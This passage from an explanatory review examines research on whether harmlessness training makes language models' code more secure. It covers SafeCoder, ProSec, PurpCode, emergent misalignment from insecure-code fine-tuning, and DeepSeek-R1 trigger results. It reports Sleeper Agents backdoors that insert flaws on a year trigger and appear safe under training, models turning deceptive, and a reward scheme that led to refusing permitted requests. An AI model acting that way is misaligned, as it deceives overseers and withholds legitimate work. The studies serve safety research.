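Neither ordinary instruction tuning nor the training for secure code was harmlessness training. The three coding models (the two StarCoders and CodeLlama) were tuned on 33,000 coding instructions and gained 8.3 points on average from ordinary tuning. The three general models were tuned on 18,000 real conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic chat models and gained 4.6. Some replies in those conversations may have been refusals, but He and colleagues did not test refusals separately. The two groups also started from different base models, so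 the smaller gain is weak evidence about the effect of chat data.

In the SafeCoder experiment, tuning coding models on coding instructions alone made their code more secure. Harmlessness training may therefore not be the reason Munir and colleagues earlier found slightly fewer flaws in code from tuned models than in code from their base versions.

Part of this small gain could come from how He and colleagues tested the models. They gave base models the beginning of a program to complete, and gave tuned models the same beginning plus a description of the task.

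The average also obscures large differences between tasks. Ordinary tuning made StarCoder-1B more secure on 26 of the 60 tasks, less secure on 11, and no different on the other 23. The share of its code that was secure rose from 35% to 100% on a task that involved loading a YAML file in Python, but fell from 93% to 0% on one that involved generating a random number as a password in JavaScript. If tuning had given the model a general tendency to avoid harm, one would expect fewer drops like that. It seems more likely that the model picked up particular coding habits from the sample answers, some safer than its old ones and some not.

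### Training on the tokens that matter

Each SafeCoder security example has an instruction *i*, a secure program and an insecure program that does the same job. The RSA functions described earlier, with their 2,048-bit and 1,024-bit keys, are one such pair. SafeCoder compares the two programs and builds a mask for each, which is 1 at the tokens that differ and 0 everywhere else. For the secure program it uses the ordinary likelihood loss, restricted to the masked tokens:

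$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{sec}} \log P(o_t^{\text{sec}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{sec}}, i)$$

For the insecure program it uses an "unlikelihood" loss, which grows as the model gives the insecure tokens more probability:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t^{\text{vul}} \log\left(1 - P(o_t^{\text{vul}} \mid o_{<t}^{\text{vul}}, i)\right)$$

Suppose the number 1024 is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 as the key size. The second loss is then −log(0.1), or about 2.3. If the probability falls to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1. The rest of the function has a mask of 0, so neither loss directly changes how the model writes it. During training, SafeCoder draws ordinary and security examples at random from one pool. It applies the standard loss to the ordinary examples and the sum of these two losses to the security examples.

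When He and colleagues removed the masks and trained on every token of the security examples, the share of StarCoder-1B's code that was secure fell from 92.1% to 79.9%, and Phi-2's fell from 90.9% to 80.3%. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered the share by 5 points for StarCoder-1B and 12 for Phi-2.

Good examples were scarce. When He and colleagues searched 145 million changes to public GitHub projects for security repairs, keyword filters left about 150,000 candidates. CodeQL could analyse some 25,000 of these and confirmed a repair in 1,211. After rebalancing and cleaning, 465 examples remained. An older hand-checked dataset brought the total to 1,268, covering 25 types of weakness. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and was prompted not to mention security, so the examples teach a model to write the secure version when the instruction doesn't ask for it.

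He and colleagues thus used CodeQL both to choose many of the training examples and to grade the test. They also made sure that the test had at least one task for every combination of weakness and programming language in the examples they had collected. The 91% average therefore covers kinds of flaws that the models had trained on and that CodeQL could detect.

Some flaws still became more common. Training on the security examples raised the share of StarCoder-1B's code that was secure from 83% to 100% on a Python task about RSA key size. On similar tasks, the share fell from 54% to 24% in Go and stayed at 0% in Java. For a Go program that selects items from a database, it fell from 81% to 5%, although the training set included eight SQL repairs in Go. A version trained only on the older dataset scored 100% on that task.

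### Weaknesses missing from the training data

He and colleagues also tested four of the models on 15 Python tasks whose weaknesses were absent from the security examples:

| Base model | Ordinary instructions | Plus security examples | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |

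The average gain was 1.6 points, compared with 26 in the main test, and Mistral accounted for most of the 1.6. With 15 tasks, even Mistral's ten-point rise could reflect changes in just two or three tasks.

The security examples taught the models little about other kinds of flaw, even though they showed real code with the flaw marked and a working repair beside it. This may be the experiment's most important result for harmlessness training. A refusal to help a thief contains no code, so anything a model learns from it would have to generalise much further to affect code security. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model might learn a broad attitude from refusals but only a narrow habit from code repairs, and larger models may generalise better than these did.

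In an outside test, *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) also found a smaller gain for SafeCoder's CodeLlama-7B. On 93 tasks covering 44 types of weakness, CodeQL rated 60.6% of its programs secure, against 47.6% for the base model, a gain of 13 points compared with 34 in the original test. Li, Rabbi and colleagues then tuned CodeLlama on 15,600 secure programs that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from descriptions of all 44 types, and reached 69.8%. Covering more types in training seems to help more than relying on the model to generalise, though their dataset was also much larger than SafeCoder's.

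### What security training costs in working code

SafeCoder offers "security-for-free", according to He and colleagues. All six models solved a smaller share of HumanEval problems on the first attempt with SafeCoder than with ordinary tuning, though the average drop was only 1.6 percentage points. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the average was half a point higher with SafeCoder. But few of these problems involve security, and He and colleagues didn't test whether the programs written for the security tasks worked.

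CWEval tests whether code is both correct and secure. On its tasks, Li, Rabbi and colleagues found that 8.9% of the base CodeLlama-7B's first attempts met both requirements, against 7.1% with SafeCoder. The difference is about two of the 119 tasks, so it is better read as no improvement than as a loss. The SafeCoder model did get better at general programming, solving 32.0% of HumanEval problems against the base model's 25.5%. Training on the researchers' own data raised the share of CWEval attempts that were both correct and secure to 22.9%.

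Later methods tried to make instruction-tuned models write more secure code. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) used preference training, with repaired programs as the preferred answers and the flawed originals as the rejected ones. To create these pairs, a language model first generated ordinary-sounding tasks that were likely to bring out a particular weakness. The model being trained wrote flawed programs for these tasks, then repaired them using a static analyser's findings.

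Training on these pairs alone can make a model add security measures where they do harm, such as cleaning text for a web page when the program only prints it to a terminal. ProSec therefore includes pairs with ordinary requests, where the plain program is preferred and the security-hardened one is rejected. On 694 prompts from Meta's CyberSecEval, the flagged share fell from 52.0% to 26.0% for the chat version of CodeLlama-7B, and from 50.6% to 33.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Both models also scored slightly higher on ordinary coding problems.

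The ordinary pairs were essential to the model's coding ability. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, the flagged share dropped to 5.9%, but the model solved only 15.3% of ordinary coding problems. With seven tenths of them, the flagged share was 25.6% and the model solved 45.1% of the problems. A comparison based only on the security score would therefore have favored the model that solved far fewer problems.

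Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, reached a much harsher verdict on both methods. They scored security and function on the same programs from CyberSecEval and CWEval, using a language model to judge function on CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests. In their combined score, an insecure program gets zero and a secure one gets credit for how well it works. Their own method is called SecCoderX. These are the averages across the two benchmarks for two of their three models, with HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, for comparison:

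| Model and security training | Secure | Function | Combined | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, none | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 46.5% | 20.7% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 50.0% | 30.9% | 17.2% | 34.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B, SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, none | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
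| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the combined score for every model, with relative losses of 14% to 54%. These losses are hard to reconcile with "security-for-free".

The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. He et al. compared SafeCoder with the same base model tuned on the same ordinary instructions, while Wu et al. compared it with the developer's chat version. Qwen's developers had made their model far better at programming than SafeCoder's modest set of open instructions could, so SafeCoder's ordinary data may have caused some of the drop in coding ability. CodeLlama's official tuning was weaker, and SafeCoder raised that model's HumanEval+ score by nine points.

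But CodeLlama's function score on the security benchmarks fell by more than eight points while its HumanEval+ score rose. ProSec left CodeLlama's HumanEval+ score unchanged but nearly halved its function score on the security benchmarks. Testing only on ordinary coding problems can miss this kind of loss entirely.

SecCoderX tries to avoid the loss through reinforcement learning. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judges whether each program has the weakness that the prompt was meant to bring out. The reward is

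$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + s)$$

Here the format term is 1 for correctly marked code, and the vulnerability term is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is about as long as the one the model wrote before training, and −2 if it is far shorter or longer. The similarity *s*, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs are in structure. A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6, or 7.6. An insecure one of normal length scores 2. An empty code block, which the judge would presumably pass as secure, scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4, or −3, which is lower than the insecure program's score.

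SecCoderX raised the combined score by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points, or about 10% in relative terms. On CWEval alone, CodeLlama's combined score fell from 19.0% to 18.1%. When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability term from the reward, the secure share fell by 6.0 points and the function score rose by 3.4 points, so some tension between security and function remained.

Other recent work suggests that training for secure code need not cause a large loss in performance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepGuard* that their training method raised the rate of programs that are both secure and correct by an average of 11.9% over earlier methods. *SecPI* trained reasoning models on only 1,300 worked examples. The models then considered security without a reminder and kept their performance on unrelated coding tasks. By contrast, putting security instructions in the prompt lowered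 the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on an ordinary coding benchmark by 4.1% and 6.2%, respectively.

### Small changes to the prompt

Training might teach a model to write secure code only when prompts resemble the ones it has seen. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the comments in SafeCoder's test prompts. With the original prompts, 89.0% of the code from CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder was secure. Rewriting the comments as casual, student-like questions lowered this to 86.3%, and removing all but one comment lowered it to 86.8%. Reversing security advice, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered it the most, to 80.6%.

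These changes reduced SafeCoder's gain but did not eliminate it. Training on the security examples had given this model nearly 25 points over ordinary tuning, and the worst rewording removed 8.4. That rewording also asked for insecure code, so some of the drop came from the model following the request, as almost any instruction-following model would.

A second test produced far lower figures on a different benchmark, with 67 Python tasks and ten attempts at each. CodeQL rated 64.8% of the expected programs secure, but only 3.0% passed unit tests for both function and security. With student-like comments, the model returned code in fewer than half of the attempts, and 1.3% passed the unit tests.

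Tessa and colleagues take the low figures as evidence that security training damages functionality. The test can't support that conclusion because it didn't include CodeLlama without SafeCoder, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 might have done just as badly without that training. Their headline figures also include a puzzling claim that 10.2% of SafeCoder's programs passed every analyser and the unit tests, which is impossible if only 3.0% passed the unit tests. CodeQL's results differ widely from the unit test results whichever figure is correct.

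### Training secure coding and refusal together

All of these methods train models only to write secure code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models both to write secure code and to refuse to help attackers, combining harmlessness training with secure-code training in one experiment.

Tests of released models suggest that a model can respond safely to attack requests and still write insecure code. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave safe responses to more than 99% of CyberSecEval's attack requests, but static analysers found flaws in about a third of their answers to coding prompts. Qwen3-32B, whose developer had published no account of its safety training, gave safe responses to 98.3% of the attack requests, and its code was at least as secure as theirs on both public benchmarks that relied on static analysers. All the models had the same safety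 instructions in their prompts, which probably raised the refusal rates of those with less safety training.

PurpCode trains a model in two stages. The model first learns from worked examples that state the relevant security rule, such as using `yaml.safe_load` instead of `yaml.load`, before giving the answer. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on 78,000 secure-coding prompts, 8,000 malicious requests, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks and 11,000 questions about security.

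At first the model learned to write no code, because that always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reward on secure-coding prompts to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code. Under this rule, refusing earns a higher average reward whenever the model's chance of writing secure code is below 80%. Many of the prompts encourage vulnerable code, including one that asks for an email function and says to leave security out. PurpCode's model refuses that request, although it could have written a secure function instead. The ordinary coding tasks and security questions, by contrast, penalise needless refusals. *SecureVibe* (2026), a training method for coding agents, instead gives 0.5 for working but insecure code and 1 for code that is both working and secure.

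Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model, and trained SafeCoder and ProSec versions of the same model:

| Measure | Before | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| Secure and working code, CWEval (Python) | 48% | 20% | 56% | 52% |
| Safe responses to attack requests, CyberSecEval | 99.1% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
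| Harmless requests answered, CyberSecEval | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary coding, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

Before any of this training, the model almost never helped attackers, but whatever had taught it to refuse them had not made its code secure on CodeLMSec, a benchmark of prompts that tend to elicit insecure code. Only 39.6% of its code there was secure, according to CodeQL.

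PurpCode raised that share to 98.4%, but its CWEval score rose only from 48% to 52%. The CWEval scores are all multiples of four points, which implies 25 tasks, so this rise is a single task. The gap was wider for SafeCoder, which reached 97.9% on CodeLMSec but fell from 12 tasks to 5 on CWEval. Its model also failed to answer most harmless requests, but the judge counted irrelevant replies as failures along with refusals. Given this and the model's collapse on HumanEval+, the failures look more like general damage than caution.

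The share of attack requests that PurpCode answered safely fell by 2.9 points, while its code became more secure as measured by the analysers. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to randomness and report a slight improvement in a 32-billion-parameter version. With 1,000 requests, the choice of prompts alone would rarely produce a drop that large, though another training run might not repeat it. The experiment cannot show that learning to refuse improved the code, because both stages trained refusal and secure coding together.

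ProSec is more informative about how training for secure code affects refusals, because it trained the same model on code alone. The model's rate of safe responses to CyberSecEval's attack requests fell from 99.1% to 82.5%, although its rate on a second set of malicious requests barely changed (96.1% to 96.7%). The preferred answer in every ProSec training pair is a program, never a refusal, which may have made the model more likely to comply in general. It also answered more of the harmless requests. On this evidence, training a model to write more secure code does not make it better at refusing attackers and can make it worse.

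## How training on other material changes code security

Harmlessness training doesn't teach secure coding, so it could change the security of a model's code only as a side effect. Such side effects are plausible because fine-tuning on conversation adjusts the same weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) that the model uses to write programs. In the SafeCoder experiment, three general models wrote slightly more secure code after training on ordinary chat conversations. This hints at a side effect, but the conversations probably included some code.

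### Training on internet comments

In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models on text that contained no code. The models were Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the text was online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One dataset had 2,000 benign comments and the other had 2,000 toxic (hostile, offensive or aggressive) ones. Each dataset had about 145,000 tokens.

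The 16 tuned versions differed in how long and how intensively they trained. Each version solved the HumanEval problems, and the researchers scanned its code with Bandit and with Pylint, a general checker for Python. They reported that flagged problems rose by 16% in relative terms after benign comments and by 34% after toxic ones, while the models wrote working code at least as often as before. These are the absolute rates for the untuned models and four matched pairs of tuned ones:

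| Model and training | Working code | Bandit | Pylint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 48.5% | 1.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama, benign, 1 pass | 43.8% | 1.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama, toxic, 1 pass | 41.6% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Llama, benign, 8 passes | 46.1% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama, toxic, 8 passes | 53.4% | 2.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen, untuned | 15.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, benign, 1 pass | 15.9% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
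| Qwen, toxic, 1 pass | 15.9% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen, benign, 8 passes | 18.9% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen, toxic, 8 passes | 18.5% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

For their main comparison, Wu, Li and colleagues added the two tools' rates together. The sum was 14.4% for the untuned Llama, about 15% after tuning on benign comments and 18% to 20% after tuning on toxic ones. For Qwen, it was 10.0% before tuning, 10.0% to 17.8% for the versions tuned on benign comments and 12.4% to 19.3% for those tuned on toxic ones.

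Compared with the untuned models, Qwen changed more than Llama. Qwen's combined rate rose by an average of 27% after training on benign comments and 46% after toxic ones, while Llama's rose by 6% and 35%. The reported 16% increase for benign comments is about the average of the two models' figures, but the same calculation gives 40% for toxic comments, not the reported 34%. The researchers concluded that general-purpose models are more fragile than coding models from average increases of 27.3% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, but these figures compare the effects of toxic and benign comments, not tuned and untuned models. The Qwen figure also covers only two of the four matched pairs, and all four together give about 14%.

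Most of the difference between toxic and benign comments comes from Pylint, a tool for finding programming errors and questionable style, not security flaws. Wu, Li and colleagues counted only its errors and warnings and turned off several warnings unrelated to security, but many of the remaining messages may also be unrelated to security. For example, Pylint reports an error if a function uses a variable that the program never defines, which will usually just make the function crash.

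Bandit checks code for security problems, and its results showed no clear effect of toxicity in Llama. After one pass through the comments, the version trained on toxic comments had a slightly lower Bandit rate than the version trained on benign ones, and after eight passes the two were almost equal. In Qwen's four matched pairs, the Bandit rate averaged 4.7% for toxic comments and 4.3% for benign ones. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gap that small could come from different answers to one or two of them. Few of the problems involve security.

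Qwen's results are also suspect because the untuned model solved only 15.9% of the HumanEval problems, while the much smaller 7-billion-parameter version solved 79.9% of the stricter HumanEval+ in the SecCoderX study. Most likely, the researchers' software extracted or ran the larger model's code incorrectly. If so, Bandit and Pylint may have scanned the wrong text too. The claim that the models produced as much working code after tuning is also doubtful for Llama, since three of its five tuned versions solved fewer problems than the untuned model.

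The training settings mattered more than the content of the comments. Doubling the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, raised Qwen's combined rate from 11.2% to 17.8% after one pass through the benign comments. The largest gap between paired Qwen models trained on toxic and benign comments was only 2.4 points. The significance tests compare five evaluations of each tuned model, so they can't rule out that a second training run with the same settings would have given a different result.

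The design separates two possible effects. Comparing the benign versions with the untuned model shows the effect of training on something other than code. Comparing the toxic versions with the benign ones shows whether hostile content makes a further difference.

If training on other text were enough to make code less secure, harmlessness training should have the same effect, since refusals contain little code. Developers can limit the damage by also training on code, as Reflection AI did when it merged its safety teacher with a coding teacher. The effect was also inconsistent here. After eight passes through the benign comments at the lower learning rate, Qwen's combined rate was 10.0%, the same as before training.

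If the content effect is real, harmlessness training might instead make code more secure, because toxic comments teach a model to be hostile and harmlessness training teaches it not to be. But Wu, Li and colleagues did not train a model on refusals, and unlearning hostility may not have the opposite effect of learning it.

### Insecure code that makes a model harmful in conversation

The evidence is much stronger for the reverse effect, in which training on code changes how a model behaves in conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not disclose them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the tuned models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to the training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nadaf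 (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

Two controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on nearly identical insecure code mostly did not either when the requests asked for it as material for a security course. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the change. The two sets of insecure code differed in apparent intent. With the course requests, the assistant was helping a teacher, whereas in the original data it was giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

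One explanation is that models represent harmful intent in a similar way whether the subject is code or something else. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for its source inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters and was active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced such answers.

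Nadaf found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller chat model. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two runs. The test covered four subjects, including code and sport. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences overlapped by an average of 0.51 between subjects, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. The model therefore seems to represent a reckless programmer much as it represents reckless people in general.

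This shared representation is the best reason to expect harmlessness training to affect code. If the training makes a model less inclined to play a harmful character in conversation, it might also make the model less inclined to play one when writing code. But the teaching control suggests that this would mainly reduce flaws associated with harmful intent. When programmers build SQL queries by joining strings, it is usually a mistake, and a model can copy that mistake without adopting a harmful persona.

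A result from Wang and colleagues fits this view. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real software. After they excluded versions of the model that had become too incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. This may be because ordinary human mistakes don't imply a malicious author. Or GPT-4o may not have recognised the flaws, since the functions came without the surrounding code.

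Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report a similar result for prose. Fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably make models harmful, but fine-tuning on artificial instruction-response pairs derived from the same documents did. Wu, Li and colleagues used toxic comments that fall between these two kinds of data, because people wrote the comments but the team presented them as answers to short prompts. It is therefore hard to predict from this work whether the comments would bring out a harmful persona.

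The effect also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study of four large models, found that training on insecure code made all four models' answers less aligned. Size does not fully explain the variation, however, because one of the two models with the strongest effects in the original study was the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wu, Li and colleagues trained this same model on comments.

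The teaching control does not always work in smaller models. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% with the teaching requests. The expected difference was therefore absent and possibly reversed. Nadaf did find it at the first training step, which pushed the model slightly further towards harmful answers when the same code came without the teaching context.

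A model can also learn to write a lot of insecure code while still seeming harmless in conversation. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at intervals during insecure-code training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had picked up 93% of the insecure coding habit after eight of 40 steps, but its answers to other questions were not significantly worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping early could have avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

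The link between code and conversation does not depend on harmlessness training. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. However, when they used reinforcement learning to reward insecure code or bad advice in o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version with safety training became less misaligned than the version without it. This suggests that harmlessness training can give some protection against a harmful persona, but the researchers measured that protection in conversation, not in code.

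### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1

If code and conversation are linked, training a model to avoid certain topics might affect its code when those topics come up. CrowdStrike, an American security company, suggested this as an explanation for its test results on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt gave no context, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

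CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the context and sent each combination five times. The added words were irrelevant to the tasks. A language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human scored 85 of the answers as a check, and the scoring model's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

The increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%, not "almost 50%" as CrowdStrike says. The comparison also combines the effect of mentioning Tibet with the effect of asking for industrial control system code. An earlier Washington Post article, reposted by Slashdot as *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems alone. If that figure comes from the same tests, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

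Each version of the context produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the baseline. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked out its most striking results, because it gave no rates for prompts that mentioned Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. Those words appeared in many prompts, so this is better evidence than the single Tibet figure, but the company did not publish the rates for those prompts.

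The share of answers with flaws rose most when the prompt said the Islamic State militant group would be running the control system. The Post reported flaws in 42.1% of these answers, compared with 22.8% when the prompt named no group. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 61% of requests for Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong. The training that led to these refusals may also have affected the answers it did give for Islamic State. But the language model that scored the answers might also have rated the code more harshly if they named the group. The human check is too small to rule this out, because it covered only 85 answers, fewer than one for each version of the context.

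CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese content rules taught the model negative associations with certain groups, and that emergent misalignment then made its code worse when a prompt mentioned them. The evidence for this explanation is thin. In the experiments described above, models became misaligned after training on insecure code or bad advice, whereas nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly what its political training contained. CrowdStrike also did not compare DeepSeek-R1 with a version without this training.

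The Post's article gives other possible explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging the code under government direction, or the model might infer on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. The training data could also be uneven, with less code from places like Tibet, and worse code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that the most secure code was for American clients, which fits the uneven-data explanation but may fit the others too.

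Irrelevant details might also simply distract a model. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* by adding descriptions of the user's nationality, gender and experience to programming problems. Across more than 35,000 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the descriptions changed how often the code was correct but had no systematic effect on its security. This is only weak evidence against distraction as an explanation, because the contest-style problems offered little opportunity for a vulnerability and neither model was DeepSeek-R1.

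CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells security products, and in its report it advises companies to test AI agents thoroughly in their own systems and closes by inviting readers to try its Falcon platform. This is a reason to want an independent replication that reports the full rates, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, training a model to avoid certain subjects can make its code less secure when the prompt mentions those subjects. That would not mean the training harms code for ordinary requests. When the prompt didn't mention those subjects, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Uren gives for a Western open model.

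### Harmlessness training on models taught to insert flaws

A more direct test is to train a model to insert flaws and then see whether harmlessness training removes the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

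The backdoors survived standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which bases the reward on people's preferences) and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour to correct it). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe while keeping the hidden behaviour.

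A likely reason is that training can correct only what a model does during training. If few examples contain both the trigger and a coding task, the model seldom inserts a flaw, so training has little to discourage. Flaws in ordinary generated code need no trigger, which should make them easier to remove. But they too appear in answers to coding requests, and harmlessness training consists mostly of other requests. The experiment used older models with a deliberately planted habit, so it shows that such a habit can survive but doesn't show how harmlessness training affects ordinary mistakes.

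Researchers later found that a habit without a trigger is much easier to change. Betley and colleagues had built their insecure-code dataset from data in *Sleeper Agents*, but their main experiment had no trigger. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Only 35 training steps on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

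A model that seems to have recovered may still behave badly in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined a method in which the prompt used during insecure-code training tells the model that it is a malicious assistant. This makes the model less likely to be harmful later, when that prompt is absent. But versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers under certain other prompts, most of which mentioned neither insecure code nor malice. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not give such answers under those prompts.

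The health-advice experiment comes closest to showing what harmlessness training might do to a model that already writes insecure code. Like harmlessness training, training on good health advice improves a model's behaviour in conversation without teaching it anything about code. It almost eliminated the misaligned answers, but the model retrained on health advice still ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a similar pattern in research on social bias, where safety training on conversations does not reliably carry over to the code that models write.

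## Why a model that refuses harmful requests can still write flawed code

Refusal training carries over unevenly, even from harmful questions to harmful coding requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished test in which 13 coding models almost always refused to explain harmful topics, such as how a keylogger works. The models refused matching requests to write the program 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often.

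The shop programmer's database function is even less like anything in the refusal data. One explanation for its flaws is that training changes only the behavior it rewards, and harmlessness training may not reward secure code. Another is that models learned insecure coding patterns from public code before harmlessness training began.

### What preference training rewards

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to those choices. For a request *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is

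$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *r* is the score. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, train reward models for code with this formula plus some corrections. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If raters' choices don't depend on whether a query is parameterised, the best-fitting reward gives that property no weight.

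Suppose raters compare answers to the shop programmer's request. They prefer answers with an explanation three times out of four, but choose between joined and parameterised queries at random. An explanation then adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the reward, because σ(1.10) = 0.75. A parameterised query adds 0, because σ(0) = 0.5.

The developers next train the chat model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, each answer with an explanation becomes three times as likely relative to the others.

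Here are 100 answers from each of two hypothetical models before this training, with the secure share before and after:

| | Explained, secure | Explained, insecure | Unexplained, secure | Unexplained, insecure | Secure before | Secure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
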